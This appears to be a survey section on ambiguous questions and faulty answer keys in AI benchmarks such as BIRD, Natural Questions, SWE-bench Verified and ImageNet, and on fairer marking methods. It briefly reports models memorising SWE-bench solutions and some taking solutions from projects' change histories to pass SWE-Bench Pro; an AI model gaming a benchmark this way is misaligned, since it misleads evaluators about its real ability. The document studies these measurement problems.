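CHESS came first again, but MAC-SQL came last of the six, so its rise to 5th place on the smaller sample may have been partly luck. The two experiments also differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues ran every system on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had a language model judge the answers and told it to accept harmless differences such as extra columns.

Zhou and colleagues take a more theoretical approach to the same problem. They ask how far apart two systems must be for their order to survive the correction of all the faulty questions. Correcting one question can change the gap between two systems by at most two marks, if one system gains a mark and the other loses one. If this happened on all 564 questions that they estimate to be faulty, in a random direction each time, the standard deviation of the change would be

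2 × √564 / 1,534 = 3.1 points

A lead would then have to be at least about 5.1 points (1.645 × 3.1) to give 95% confidence that it would remain after the benchmark was corrected. By this standard, the top system on BIRD's development set isn't reliably better than any of the next 20.

This is a worst case, because many corrections would affect both systems in the same way or not at all. If only a quarter of them changed the gap, by one mark each, the required lead would be about 1.3 points. But the calculation also assumes that corrections favour neither system on average. Jin and Zhu's results suggest otherwise for some pairs, since a system that has learned the annotators' mistakes will lose marks more often than it gains them. Such a system might lose even a lead of more than 5 points.

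### Isolating the effect of ambiguity

Both studies show that the ranking of systems on BIRD depends heavily on faults in its answer key. Neither can show how much of the reordering comes from ambiguity, because their final versions of the benchmark changed several things at once.

A cleaner experiment would start with questions whose references are all valid, then add only the words needed to rule out every interpretation except the reference's. The hints, databases and references would stay the same, and each system would answer both versions several times. Any change in the rankings that persisted across runs would then come from the ambiguity. Researchers could also keep the systems' original answers and mark them twice, first against the single reference and then against every valid interpretation, which would avoid differences between runs.

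The closest existing comparison uses the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev described earlier. Zhu and Choi tested five leading open-source systems on both:

| System | Original questions and hints | Corrected questions and hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch-SQL | 82.9% | 88.2% | 5.2 |
| GenaSQL | 81.7% | 84.9% | 3.2 |
| Contextual-SQL | 75.1% | 79.1% | 4.0 |
| SHARE | 71.3% | 75.7% | 4.4 |
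| CSC-SQL | 71.1% | 75.7% | 4.6 |

The ranking hardly changed, apart from a tie at the bottom. This is larger and probably better evidence than the sample of 100, and it suggests that unclear questions alone don't reorder systems whose scores are several points apart. The comparison doesn't fully isolate ambiguity, since the second version also corrects wrong hints and changes more of the references.

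The gains differ by up to 2 points, which is enough to reverse a small lead. The difference can be larger for a system that has learned the correctors' habits. Zhu and Choi trained an earlier version of ReViSQL on their own corrected questions, and it gained only 1.4 points from the clearer wording and hints. Its lead over OpenSearch-SQL shrank from 4.4 points to 0.6.

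## Ambiguous questions in other benchmarks

Benchmarks for factual questions, programming and image recognition also tend to accept only one answer when several would be acceptable. The number of such questions in a benchmark doesn't reliably indicate how many marks are lost because of them.

### Factual questions with several answers

Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, includes the question "when did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out". The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so either date is a fair answer.

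Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions. For the development and test questions, two people searched separately and a third reviewed what they found. About half of the development questions and 56% of the test questions had more than one answer. A sample of 100 items shows what such questions leave open (some fit several rows):

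| Open choice | Share | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| which event | 39% | the season in which Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy* | 5 (informally) or 7 (legally) |
| which property | 27% | the number of episodes in a season of *Seven Deadly Sins* | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| which person or thing | 23% | the career sacks of the American footballer Clay Matthews | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.) or 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
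| what kind of answer | 16% | who sings "What a Beautiful Name" | the group or its lead singer |
| which time | 13% | when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out | a different date each year |

Many of these ambiguities become apparent only when one looks up the facts. The Clay Matthews question, for example, seems clear to anyone who has heard of only one of the two players. A program given only the wording of the questions correctly judged whether they were ambiguous 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common verdict.

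People also miss interpretations when they search alone. Min and colleagues compared lists of answers with an F1 score, which is 100 when two lists are identical. Two workers who searched separately scored 61 against each other, while the researchers and the workers scored 89 on a sample of 50 reviewed questions. As with database queries, people seem to agree more about an interpretation once someone has written it out.

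#### What the ambiguity costs

Suppose the benchmark accepted one answer per question and each plausible answer were equally likely to be the accepted one. The ceiling formula would then give about 68% for the development questions:

0.49 + 0.23/2 + 0.14/3 + 0.13/4 ≈ 0.68

The four terms are for questions with one, two, three, and four or more answers. The real ceiling must be higher, because some answers are more likely than others and the test set has answers from five annotators, any of which is normally accepted as correct. But those annotators gave matching answers only 49.2% of the time, which Min and colleagues attribute largely to ambiguity.

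The best model of the time matched an accepted answer on about 42% of the questions. Min and colleagues read 50 of its answers and found that it was right on 13 (65%) of the 20 questions that had a single answer. They conclude that the benchmark may substantially understate accuracy. Some understatement is plausible, but with 20 questions the true accuracy on single-answer questions could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. A human reader also accepts wordings that an exact match rejects.

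Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a larger test in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, using a small language model to sort questions from four benchmarks into clear and underspecified ones. The model labelled 16% of the questions from TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, as underspecified, and 53% of those from FRAMES, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. These shares are rough, because the model agreed with an expert's labels on only 77% of a test set.

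Another model then rewrote each underspecified question to make it clear. On those from Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o gained 8 points and Gemini lost 2, perhaps because quiz writers already try to allow only one answer.

The rewriting model could see the reference answers, so Huang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit. The rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a question can narrow the possibilities without using any of those words. Some of the questions had faults other than ambiguity. One asks for the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals, but its reference answer, "Operation Neptune", was the naval part of the Normandy landings. A rewrite that leads models to this wrong answer hides the error.

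*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) describes a way to rewrite questions using context that leaves out the answer. With the rewritten questions, accuracy rose by an average of 13 points across the models and datasets tested. This is better evidence that unclear wording lowers accuracy, although added context can also supply facts that a model didn't know.

Natural Questions no longer separates the leading models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes both Natural Questions and TriviaQA as saturated, and presents a replacement in which every question must have "a single, indisputable answer". Researchers still use Natural Questions to study ambiguity, as Huang and colleagues did in 2026.

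### When a town and its country are both right

A question with only one meaning can still have several true answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, ask where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. "The Barbican Centre", "London" and "the UK" are all correct, but "the UK" is less informative than "London". These answers differ from alternative names such as "Ford" and "Ford Motor Company", which identify the same company equally well.

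Yona and colleagues took 12,452 questions about people, places and works from the benchmark EntityQuestions. A language model wrote less specific versions of each answer, using short descriptions from the public database Wikidata. For example, the answers for the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis were "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". The team checked the answers to 124 questions by hand and found all of them true, though a few gave almost no information, such as "a music label" as the label representing a singer.

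Nearly every question in this collection has more than one acceptable level of detail. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a measure of how specific a text is, reports one level for 2% of the questions, two for 22%, three for 62% and four for 14%.

The effect on ordinary scores is nevertheless small. Google's PaLM 2-L matched the original reference on 49.5% of the questions, and on another 5.6% its answer was correct but less specific than the reference. Models usually answer in detail, as the original benchmark requires, so this convention resolves most of the ambiguity about how specific to be. A model with better knowledge could avoid most of the 5.6-point loss by giving the more specific answer, such as the name of the town, so the ambiguity lowers the accuracy ceiling by less than 5.6 points.

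Grading answers at a single level of detail mainly hides partial knowledge. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, it gave three different dates, all in 1958, the correct year. They then had a model answer each question several times and return only what its answers had in common. With this method, accepting less specific answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points, compared with about 5 without it. Some of that gain may be luck, since a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name more easily than it can guess a city.

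The most recent work, *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, November 2026), trains models to do this without repeated sampling. Ellinger and Groh asked four models about the births and deaths of well-known people, 20 times per question. They then trained the model to give the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared, such as the year. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 points, depending on the model, when true but less specific answers counted as right.

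The same training could lower a model's score on a benchmark that accepts only full dates, because a cautious answer of "1879" would be marked wrong, while a lucky guess at the day would be marked right. Ellinger and Groh, by contrast, count an answer as wrong if it is more specific than the reference, since the reference can't confirm the extra detail. A model that correctly names the day therefore fails if the reference has only the year.

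### Programming tasks and hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task gives the model an issue (a bug report or change request) from one of 12 public Python projects, and the project's code. Hidden tests check the model's changes. These tests come from the solution the project's developers adopted, so a model that solves the problem another way can fail them.

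OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that could reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

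The two kinds of fault overlap heavily. Underspecified issues affected 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests affected 61.1%, which adds up to 99.4%. Only 68.3% of the tasks were discarded, so at least 31.1% must have had both faults. At most 7.2% had an underspecified issue but fair tests. The 38.3% is deliberately cautious, because it includes every issue that at least one of three developers flagged. If no two developers had flagged the same issue, each would have flagged only about 13% on average.

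One discarded task contains both faults. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting, and asks whether they are missing something. The issue leaves open whether the setting should be fixed or removed. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers settled on in a discussion the model can't see. Even a model that chose to remove the setting would therefore have practically no chance of passing.

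GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise came from easier tasks in the new selection, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

#### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, only 6 points more than six months earlier. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, despite the earlier screening:

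| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests insist on details of the code that the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible and all the others solvable, a model that used only the issue and the code could score at most 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. A model that draws on details from its training data, as GPT-5.2 did, can exceed this limit.

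OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had memorized parts of it. It had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, and all three reproduced some of the solutions or descriptions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one task's description and solution when given only its ID. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

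#### Unclear issues and faulty tests

OpenAI's examples show why the first two rows of the table need separate treatment. In one, a user of the code-checking tool Pylint asks for diagrams that include the types written in the code. The request is clear, but the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. Correct solutions fail if they don't use that name, even though it makes no difference to the user.

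In the second example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fix only the described bug and fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, renames this category "underspecified prompts". The SymPy description isn't ambiguous by the definition used for text-to-SQL, because it has one clear meaning. The tests also require work that the description doesn't mention, which is closer to a reference error.

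The scikit-learn issue is therefore the closest match to a question like "Who is the tallest superhero?", but it is unclear from OpenAI's figures how many tasks resemble it. The figures show that the loss per faulty task is larger than in text-to-SQL. A model can often guess which of two interpretations a query writer chose, but it is unlikely to guess an arbitrary function name or an unreported bug.

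In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation later that year after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken (34.1%), while AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 (27.4%). The agents could inspect each project's code, which helped them distinguish ambiguity that a careful programmer could resolve from requirements that nobody could infer.

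The best models had already passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed 19.7%, so even on the lower count at least 7.7% of the tasks were broken but still passed. Some of these passed because their tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. Others may have passed because models copied the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

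### Photographs with several objects

ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 photographs, each with one right answer from a list of 1,000 classes. That answer usually came from the search term that found the photograph. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that annotators only had to confirm the proposed label, so they had no occasion to mention anything else in the picture. For that study, researchers asked people to label each distinct object in 10,000 of the photographs.

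*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) went further and used a new set of labels to score both the models and the original labels. The latest models had begun to score higher than the original labels, and gains on the original labels had become a weaker guide to gains on the new ones. A model that identifies pictures better than the original labels do will lose marks wherever the two differ, so the original labels were nearing the end of their usefulness. Pourreza and Rafiei did the reverse for text-to-SQL, scoring a new answer key against the old one.

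*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough relabelling. Seven trained annotators checked all 50,000 photographs with help from AI models. They found that 33.3% contain objects from several classes. One photograph labelled "computer mouse", for example, also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. They also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, such as a "pier" label on a photograph of a suspension bridge. The 12% includes the labels of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

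Four earlier studies estimated the share of photographs with several valid labels at 11.0%, 14.9%, 18.3% and 21.6%. The new figure is higher partly because the annotators began by marking every object they could find. Volkov and colleagues dropped that rule because the results depended on how hard each annotator looked for objects a few dozen pixels wide. They then asked the annotators to mark objects that stand out at first sight.

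#### Scores under the new labels

The new labels accept any valid class for a photograph and leave out the photographs with none. They changed some models' scores much more than others':

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | trained on labelled images | 91.33% | 91.38% |
| EfficientNetV2 | trained on labelled images | 87.07% | 88.23% |
| SigLIP2 | vision-language model | 85.82% | 88.43% |
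| GPT-5.4 | general-purpose model | 72.54% | 77.64% |

EfficientNetV2 leads SigLIP2 by 1.25 points under the original labels but trails it by 0.2 points under the improved ones. Ambiguity and label errors both contributed to this reversal, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

If the original label for every photograph with several objects had been chosen by a coin toss between two of them, no model's expected accuracy could have exceeded about 83%. EVA-02 scored 91%, so the original label must be much easier to predict than a coin toss. A model can learn from ImageNet's training photographs which object the label usually describes.

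A model can also learn the mistakes in the labels. Among the photographs whose original label is still valid, EVA-02 gets about 42,570 right under the new labels, and it can't have done better on them under the old ones. Yet it gets about 43,940 right in total under the old labels. The other 1,370 or more must come from the 4,150 photographs whose old label is now considered wrong, so EVA-02 reproduced the wrong label on at least about a third of them. Zhu and Choi found the same effect with BIRD's uncorrected references.

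Despite these problems, accuracy on the original 2012 labels is still the most commonly reported score in image recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues.

### Why the losses differ

The figures below are not strictly comparable, because each study measured a different kind of loss, but they show how loosely the amount of ambiguity is tied to its cost:

| Benchmark | Items affected | Points at stake |
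|---|---|---|
| BIRD, with corrected references | roughly 6–10% have a choice that changes the answer | 4–5 |
| EntityQuestions | 98% have several levels of detail | about 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16% have faulty tests or descriptions | up to 16 |
| ImageNet | 33% have several valid labels | 0–6, including label errors |

**Recognising a second valid answer** is easiest for images. Once annotators have listed the valid classes for a photograph, a program only has to check whether the model's answer is on the list. Factual answers can be worded in many ways, but a language model can judge most of them. Ellinger and Groh found that GPT-6 Luna and a person agreed on whether an answer was correct in 93% of 96 cases. Level of detail is harder to judge, since two people agreed on which of two answers was more specific only 68% of the time. A second interpretation of an SQL question needs its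 own query, but the program that compares results can stay the same. Software is hardest because nobody can list every valid solution. Tests would have to check only what the program does, but developers usually write them to check one particular change.

A list of possible answers can reveal which interpretation the authors had in mind. If the Harry Potter question came with four dates, and 16 November 2001 was the only one that was correct under any interpretation, it would be clear that the question was about the cinema release. Natural Questions and BIRD provide no such options. ImageNet has a fixed list of classes, but the list doesn't help with the photograph of the desk because it includes both "computer mouse" and "computer keyboard". In programming tasks, the existing code provides weaker clues, such as how a project normally names its functions or handles outdated settings.

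The benchmarks also differ in whether anyone could have cleared up the ambiguity. People who search the web can say what they meant, and *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous searches. But annotators, not the people who searched, chose the reference answers in Natural Questions, so a user's reply might not match them. For Spider, the same student wrote the question and the query and could have explained both. The scikit-learn developers discussed their warning before agreeing on its wording, and a human contributor could have joined the discussion. For ImageNet, there is often nobody to ask, because the label records a search term and not anyone's decision about which object in the photograph mattered.

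## Ways to mark ambiguous questions fairly

Benchmark builders can deal with an ambiguous question by changing the question, the answer key or the task they set the model. Each approach removes some guesswork from the score, but also takes up experts' time, makes the questions less realistic, or lets wrong answers pass.

### Rewriting or dropping the question

The most direct remedy is to add the missing detail, so that only one interpretation remains. Zhu and Choi and two other researchers did this for BIRD-Platinum, the corrected training questions behind ReViSQL. Their SQL experts worked from a checklist of 15 points. Five concern the question:

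- Can the database answer it?
- Does it have a single interpretation?
- Does it specify the output, including whether to remove repeats?
- Does the answer contain any rows?
- Does every condition in the question narrow the result?

Two more points concern the hint, which must be relevant and consistent with the question. The other eight concern the reference query, including how it handles output columns, ties, repeats and missing values.

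Each question then goes through five stages:

1. An AI reviewer runs up to 30 test queries and reports suspected faults.
2. An expert applies the checklist before reading the AI's report, then drafts a correction using both.
3. A second expert checks the question and the draft independently. If the two disagree, a third expert revises the correction.
4. If the disagreement persists, three experts meet to settle it. They drop the question if the database can't answer it.
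5. A program checks that the corrected query returns at least one row and that its result differs from the original query's.

The order in stage 2 matters because the AI reviewer misses about three-quarters of the errors, and an expert who read its report first might check only the parts it flagged.

The experts changed the reference query for 52% of the questions, the wording for 26% and the hint for 18%, and they dropped 1.5%. Altogether, 61% needed some correction. The second check was worthwhile, since 16% of the first drafts failed it and some questions needed four rounds. Only five questions reached stage 4.

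Adding a sentence to an ambiguous question may be safer than rewriting it. Xu and colleagues took requests that left one choice open and settled the choice in different ways. When they added one sentence about the choice to the original request, four models answered 80.7% correctly, about the same as when the request was written to be specific from the start. When a model rewrote the whole request instead, accuracy was 8.5 or 10.5 points lower, depending on the rewriting prompt. The rewrites seldom left out the choice itself, but more often dropped another detail, such as a formula, an output column or a join. Human experts may rewrite more carefully, but a benchmark builder could avoid the risk by adding a sentence like "If several rows tie, return them all" and leaving the rest unchanged.

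Dropping unclear questions takes much less work. In *Declarative Techniques for NL Queries over Heterogeneous Data*, Khabiri, Kephart and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark by having a language model add conditions to Spider questions, such as requiring a country's name to have a prime number of syllables. They discarded 1,649 of the 5,456 candidates because no program returned any rows for them. People then checked the other 3,807 and kept 2,338. One question they dropped is about the number of students that faculty of each rank advise. It limits the count to those "who participate in activities that have names with" a syllable count divisible by three. The names could belong to the students, the faculty or the activities. They also dropped questions about the highest or lowest value when several rows tied for it.

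The checking took a little over 100 hours, or roughly two minutes per question. Hu and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours per question to list every interpretation and write a query for each combination. A checker who only has to decide whether to keep a question can stop after finding a second plausible meaning. Khabiri and colleagues also dropped questions for wrong answers and other faults, and they don't report how many they dropped for ambiguity.

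Both approaches make a test less like real use. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that up to 87% of queries on a database from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites are underspecified, so dropping them all could leave only about one query in eight. Zhu and Choi regard Mini-Dev with its original, faulty wording as closer to real use than the fully corrected version. A score on clear questions is good evidence that a model can write SQL, but little evidence of how it treats an unclear request.

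### Accepting more than one answer

A builder can instead keep the question and extend the answer key, so that an answer passes if its result matches any of several reference queries. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 20 of them evenly split between two interpretations, this would raise the accuracy ceiling from 90% to 100%. If the key listed the second interpretation for only 15 of the 20, the ceiling would be

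(80 + 15 + 5 × 0.5) / 100 = 97.5%

Listing every reasonable interpretation is hard, even in a benchmark designed for ambiguity. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AMBROSIA question that asks for lobbies or terraces that can accommodate 500 people. The reference query looks for places with a size of exactly 500. Most people would surely include larger ones too, but a system that does so loses the mark.

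#### Looser comparisons

Some questions with more than one correct answer need only a different way of comparing answers with the reference. One BIRD question asks for the titles of "any two papers" by a certain author, so many pairs of titles are correct. For such questions, Zhu and Choi changed the reference query to return all the author's papers. An answer passes if it contains the right number of titles and all of them are on the list. The same method would work for "Who is the tallest superhero?", where two heroes tie, if the rule accepted either hero or both. Zhu and Choi also made the comparison check the order of results when a question asks for a particular order, which BIRD's usual script does not do.

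Benchmark builders disagree about extra columns. Khabiri and colleagues accept them as long as the rows are right. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, marks them wrong in WarehouseReliabilityBench, a set of 400 tasks about two invented companies. Lee's script ignores column names and accepts more than one query for some tasks, but it checks the number of columns because someone who expects a business figure in the second column would read the wrong number if an extra column came first.

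Penalizing an extra column makes sense when another program reads the result, but the column can help when a person reads it. One AMBROSIA question asks for the salary ranges of laboratory technicians and research scientists. The system that Yin and colleagues built returned each job title beside its salary range so that the reader could tell which range belonged to which job, but the answer was marked wrong.

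Allowing extra columns also lets a model avoid choosing between interpretations. In the Ford example, a query that returns both the short and the full name would pass whichever one the reference used. This is harmless with names, but a table with two different revenue figures leaves the user to guess which one answers the question.

#### Wrong answers that pass

Every looser rule risks accepting more wrong answers, and comparing results on one database already accepts many. While Zhu and Choi were training their model, the program VeriEQL rejected 32.8% of the queries whose results matched the reference's. That share did not fall as the model improved. Some of the rejected queries may reflect a valid second reading of the question, but others are wrong. With each extra reference, a wrong query has one more result it could match by chance.

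Zhu and Choi reduced the reward for such queries instead of removing it, because VeriEQL can't handle some kinds of SQL and sometimes runs out of time. A benchmark with several reference answers could use the same check, but it would have to compare a suspicious answer with each of them.

A complete answer key still gives full marks to a model that silently picks one interpretation, even though the user may have meant another.

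### Asking for every interpretation

Some benchmarks require a model to give all the reasonable queries instead of one. Bhaskar and colleagues built the first of these, AmbiQT, by altering Spider's databases so that each of about 3,000 questions has two valid queries. For most questions, they replaced a column or table with two that have similar names. They also split some tables, so that a question could be answered with or without a join, and stored some totals and averages that a query could either look up or compute.

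A system passes if both queries are among its first five outputs. In 2023, ChatGPT passed on 9–37% of the questions, depending on the type of ambiguity, and produced at least one of the two queries on 53–78%. The other systems' five outputs often differed only trivially. For example, one question asks for the names of high school students, in a database with columns for full names and given names. T5-3B used the given name in three of its queries and nonexistent columns in the other two, so it never produced a query for the full name.

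Saparina and Lapata criticise AmbiQT's databases as unrealistic because some contain the same information under two names. For AMBROSIA, they generated 846 new databases in which ambiguity arises more naturally, and people wrote the questions. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could refer to all the activities at each gym or only to those that every gym offers.

AMBROSIA uses three scores. Let G be the set of results from the reference queries for a question, and P the set of results the system returns. Then

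recall = |G ∩ P| / |G|

precision = |G ∩ P| / |P|

and a third score, AllFound, is the share of ambiguous questions with a recall of 100%.

In 2024, Llama 3-70B was the best model at finding the interpretations of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions when the prompt had no examples. Its recall was 31%, and it found every interpretation for only 1.9% of the questions. Adding examples and definitions of the benchmark's types of ambiguity to the prompt raised its recall to 35%. AMBROSIA has 1,277 ambiguous questions with 2,965 interpretations, so a system that wrote exactly one correct query for each question would have a recall of 1,277 / 2,965, or 43%. Llama 3-70B scored lower, so it must often have failed to write even one correct query. Its recall on the unambiguous versions was about 65%, so many of the queries were hard for it to write even without ambiguity.

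#### Results in 2026

Systems have since become much better at this task, especially those trained for it. Yin and colleagues report that IntentRL, a later model from the team behind AMBROSIA, reached 82.4% recall on ambiguous questions after learning from the benchmark's training questions. A general model with 235 billion parameters reached 46.2% when prompted for several interpretations. IntentRL's recall was 69.5% on AmbiQT, which it had not trained on. A system can apparently learn which kinds of ambiguity a benchmark contains, much as it can learn question writers' conventions.

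The newest general models still miss many interpretations. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol the prompt from AMBROSIA. Sonnet found every interpretation for 26 of 90 ambiguous questions, and GPT-6 Sol did so for 18.

#### The trouble with long lists

Recall and AllFound don't penalise extra answers, so a system can raise both by guessing more. If a question has two interpretations and a system returns five different results, including the correct one for each, its recall is 100% but its precision is 40%. Precision is lower because it counts the three wrong answers, which the user would have to sort through.

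IntentRL always writes five queries, even for a clear question. Yin and colleagues compared it with their own system, AIR, which writes fewer. One part of AIR proposes the likeliest interpretation and another looks for a different one. A program then runs both queries and keeps the second only if its result differs. The test set has 440 AMBROSIA questions, of which 131 are ambiguous:

| | IntentRL | AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
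|---|---|---|
| Found every valid result | 82% | 76% |
| Found every valid result and nothing else | 20% | 49% |
| Returned more results than there are interpretations | 76% | 33% |

The ranking of the two systems reverses when extra answers count as failures. Yin and colleagues chose this stricter score themselves, and it favors AIR, but it also exposes a real weakness in IntentRL, whose users would have to choose between several answers to most questions, including many clear ones.

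The strict score is too harsh for some purposes because it penalizes an unnecessary alternative as much as a missing one. Yin and colleagues point out that a missed ambiguity can leave the user with a wrong number and no warning, while an unnecessary alternative takes only a moment of the user's time. A benchmark can report recall on ambiguous questions alongside precision on clear ones, so that readers can weigh the two themselves.

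### Checking whether the model mentions the choice

When a model returns one interpretation, a benchmark that asks for all of them can't reveal why. The model may be unable to write the other query, or it may simply not have offered it. Xu and colleagues separate these causes with sets of three requests that differ in only one phrase. In a set about film rentals, the three phrases are:

- "the average of each film's daily price"
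- "average price divided by average duration"
- "average rental price per day"

The first two phrases each specify one calculation, and the last leaves the choice open. All three requests come with the same instructions to state any important assumption and to add queries for other interpretations if the request supports them. A program marks the queries by their results, and another model judges whether the explanation mentions the choice.

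A wrong answer to a specific request means the model can't write that query. If it writes both queries when asked for each separately but returns only one for the open request, it has failed to report a choice it could have reported. If it reports a choice on a specific request, that counts as a false alarm, so a model can't do well by warning about everything.

The team built 204 such sets on 12 databases. A program generated each query, and a language model then changed one step and wrote the three requests. The models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly and almost never raised a false alarm. But even in the sets where they could write both queries, they often returned only one for the open request:

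| Model | Returned both interpretations when it could write both |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The models mentioned the choice in 38–70% of all the sets, sometimes without giving the second answer. Ties were the hardest, and no model returned both interpretations for more than one of the 22 sets about them, whereas Sonnet returned both for 68% of the sets about averages at different levels. In a query, a short instruction to keep the first few rows determines how ties are treated, and nothing in the request draws attention to it.

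Claude models wrote and reviewed the requests, which could have favoured the two Claude models in the test. Xu and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol rewrite the open requests in 60 sets, and no model's results changed significantly.

This control makes the requests artificial. Each set tests one choice and two interpretations, and none covers column choice, the most common type among the failures the team collected. The scores therefore measure how a model behaves when a request leaves a choice open, but not how often real users make such requests.

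#### Deciding first, then answering

Because the models could usually write the missing query, Xu and colleagues tried to get it from them without any training. Their method, called Decide-then-answer, has three steps:

1. The model lists the interpretations of the request and writes each out as a full request. If there is only one, it answers in a second call and stops.
2. Otherwise, it answers up to four interpretations, each in a separate call.
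3. A program runs the queries, removes any that fail, and merges those with the same result. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

They tested it with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Compared with returning a single answer, as commercial assistants usually do, it found every interpretation for 29 points more of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions and 63 points more of the team's own open requests. Most of that gain is built into the comparison, since a single query can rarely cover two interpretations. It is more informative to compare the method with one call that asks for all interpretations at once:

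| | One call for all interpretations | Decide-then-answer |
|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA questions with every interpretation found | 24% | 38% |
| Open requests with both interpretations found | 50% | 63% |
| Precision on clear AMBROSIA questions | 55% | 65% |
| Precision on specific requests | 89% | 95% |
| Model calls per request | 1 | 2.5–3.1 |

The method improves on the single call by 13 or 14 points and also returns fewer wrong queries when the request is clear. Both gains come from looking for alternatives only after classifying a request as ambiguous. The method misclassified 10–14% of the clear requests as ambiguous, but this is still much better than writing a fixed number of queries every time.

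### Letting the model ask the user

Some benchmarks let models ask clarifying questions about an unclear request, as a person could. A second model, which is given the intended meaning, plays the user and answers them.

BIRD-Interact is a benchmark of this kind, with several marked ambiguities in each task. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 of its tasks, limited to those the model could solve when given all the clarifications in advance. The model answered 22.8% correctly without asking for clarification and 74.3% when it could ask.

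Even then, it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average task. Some of its correct answers therefore depended on lucky guesses, which a score based only on the final result can't detect. The researchers also report a stricter score, which counts a task as a success only if the model answers correctly and asks about every marked ambiguity.

Asking more questions raises the score, but with diminishing returns. The model scored 64.9% when the researchers told it to ask 2 questions and 88.9% when they told it to ask 10. In the second case, about 3 questions concerned details that the benchmark doesn't count as ambiguities, and about 2 had no answer in the task. If marking doesn't take the number of questions into account, a model can score higher by asking more questions than most users would tolerate.

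#### Giving the answer away

A simulated user that can see the reference query can reveal too much. A model might ask "What exactly should the query return?" and receive a description of the answer. The score would then measure how well the model extracts information from the simulated user. BIRD-Interact's simulated user first checks whether the task's description contains an answer to the question. If it does, the simulated user replies using only the relevant part.

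*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter rules. Three language models vote on whether each question is relevant, technical or irrelevant. A relevant question addresses the actual ambiguity and gets a reply based on the intended meaning. A technical question concerns something secondary, such as row order, and gets a reply based on fragments of the reference query. An irrelevant question, or an attempt to obtain the reference query, gets a fixed refusal. In a manual check of 220 of the simulated user's turns, about 95% of the labels were right, and no reply revealed any SQL or details of the tables.

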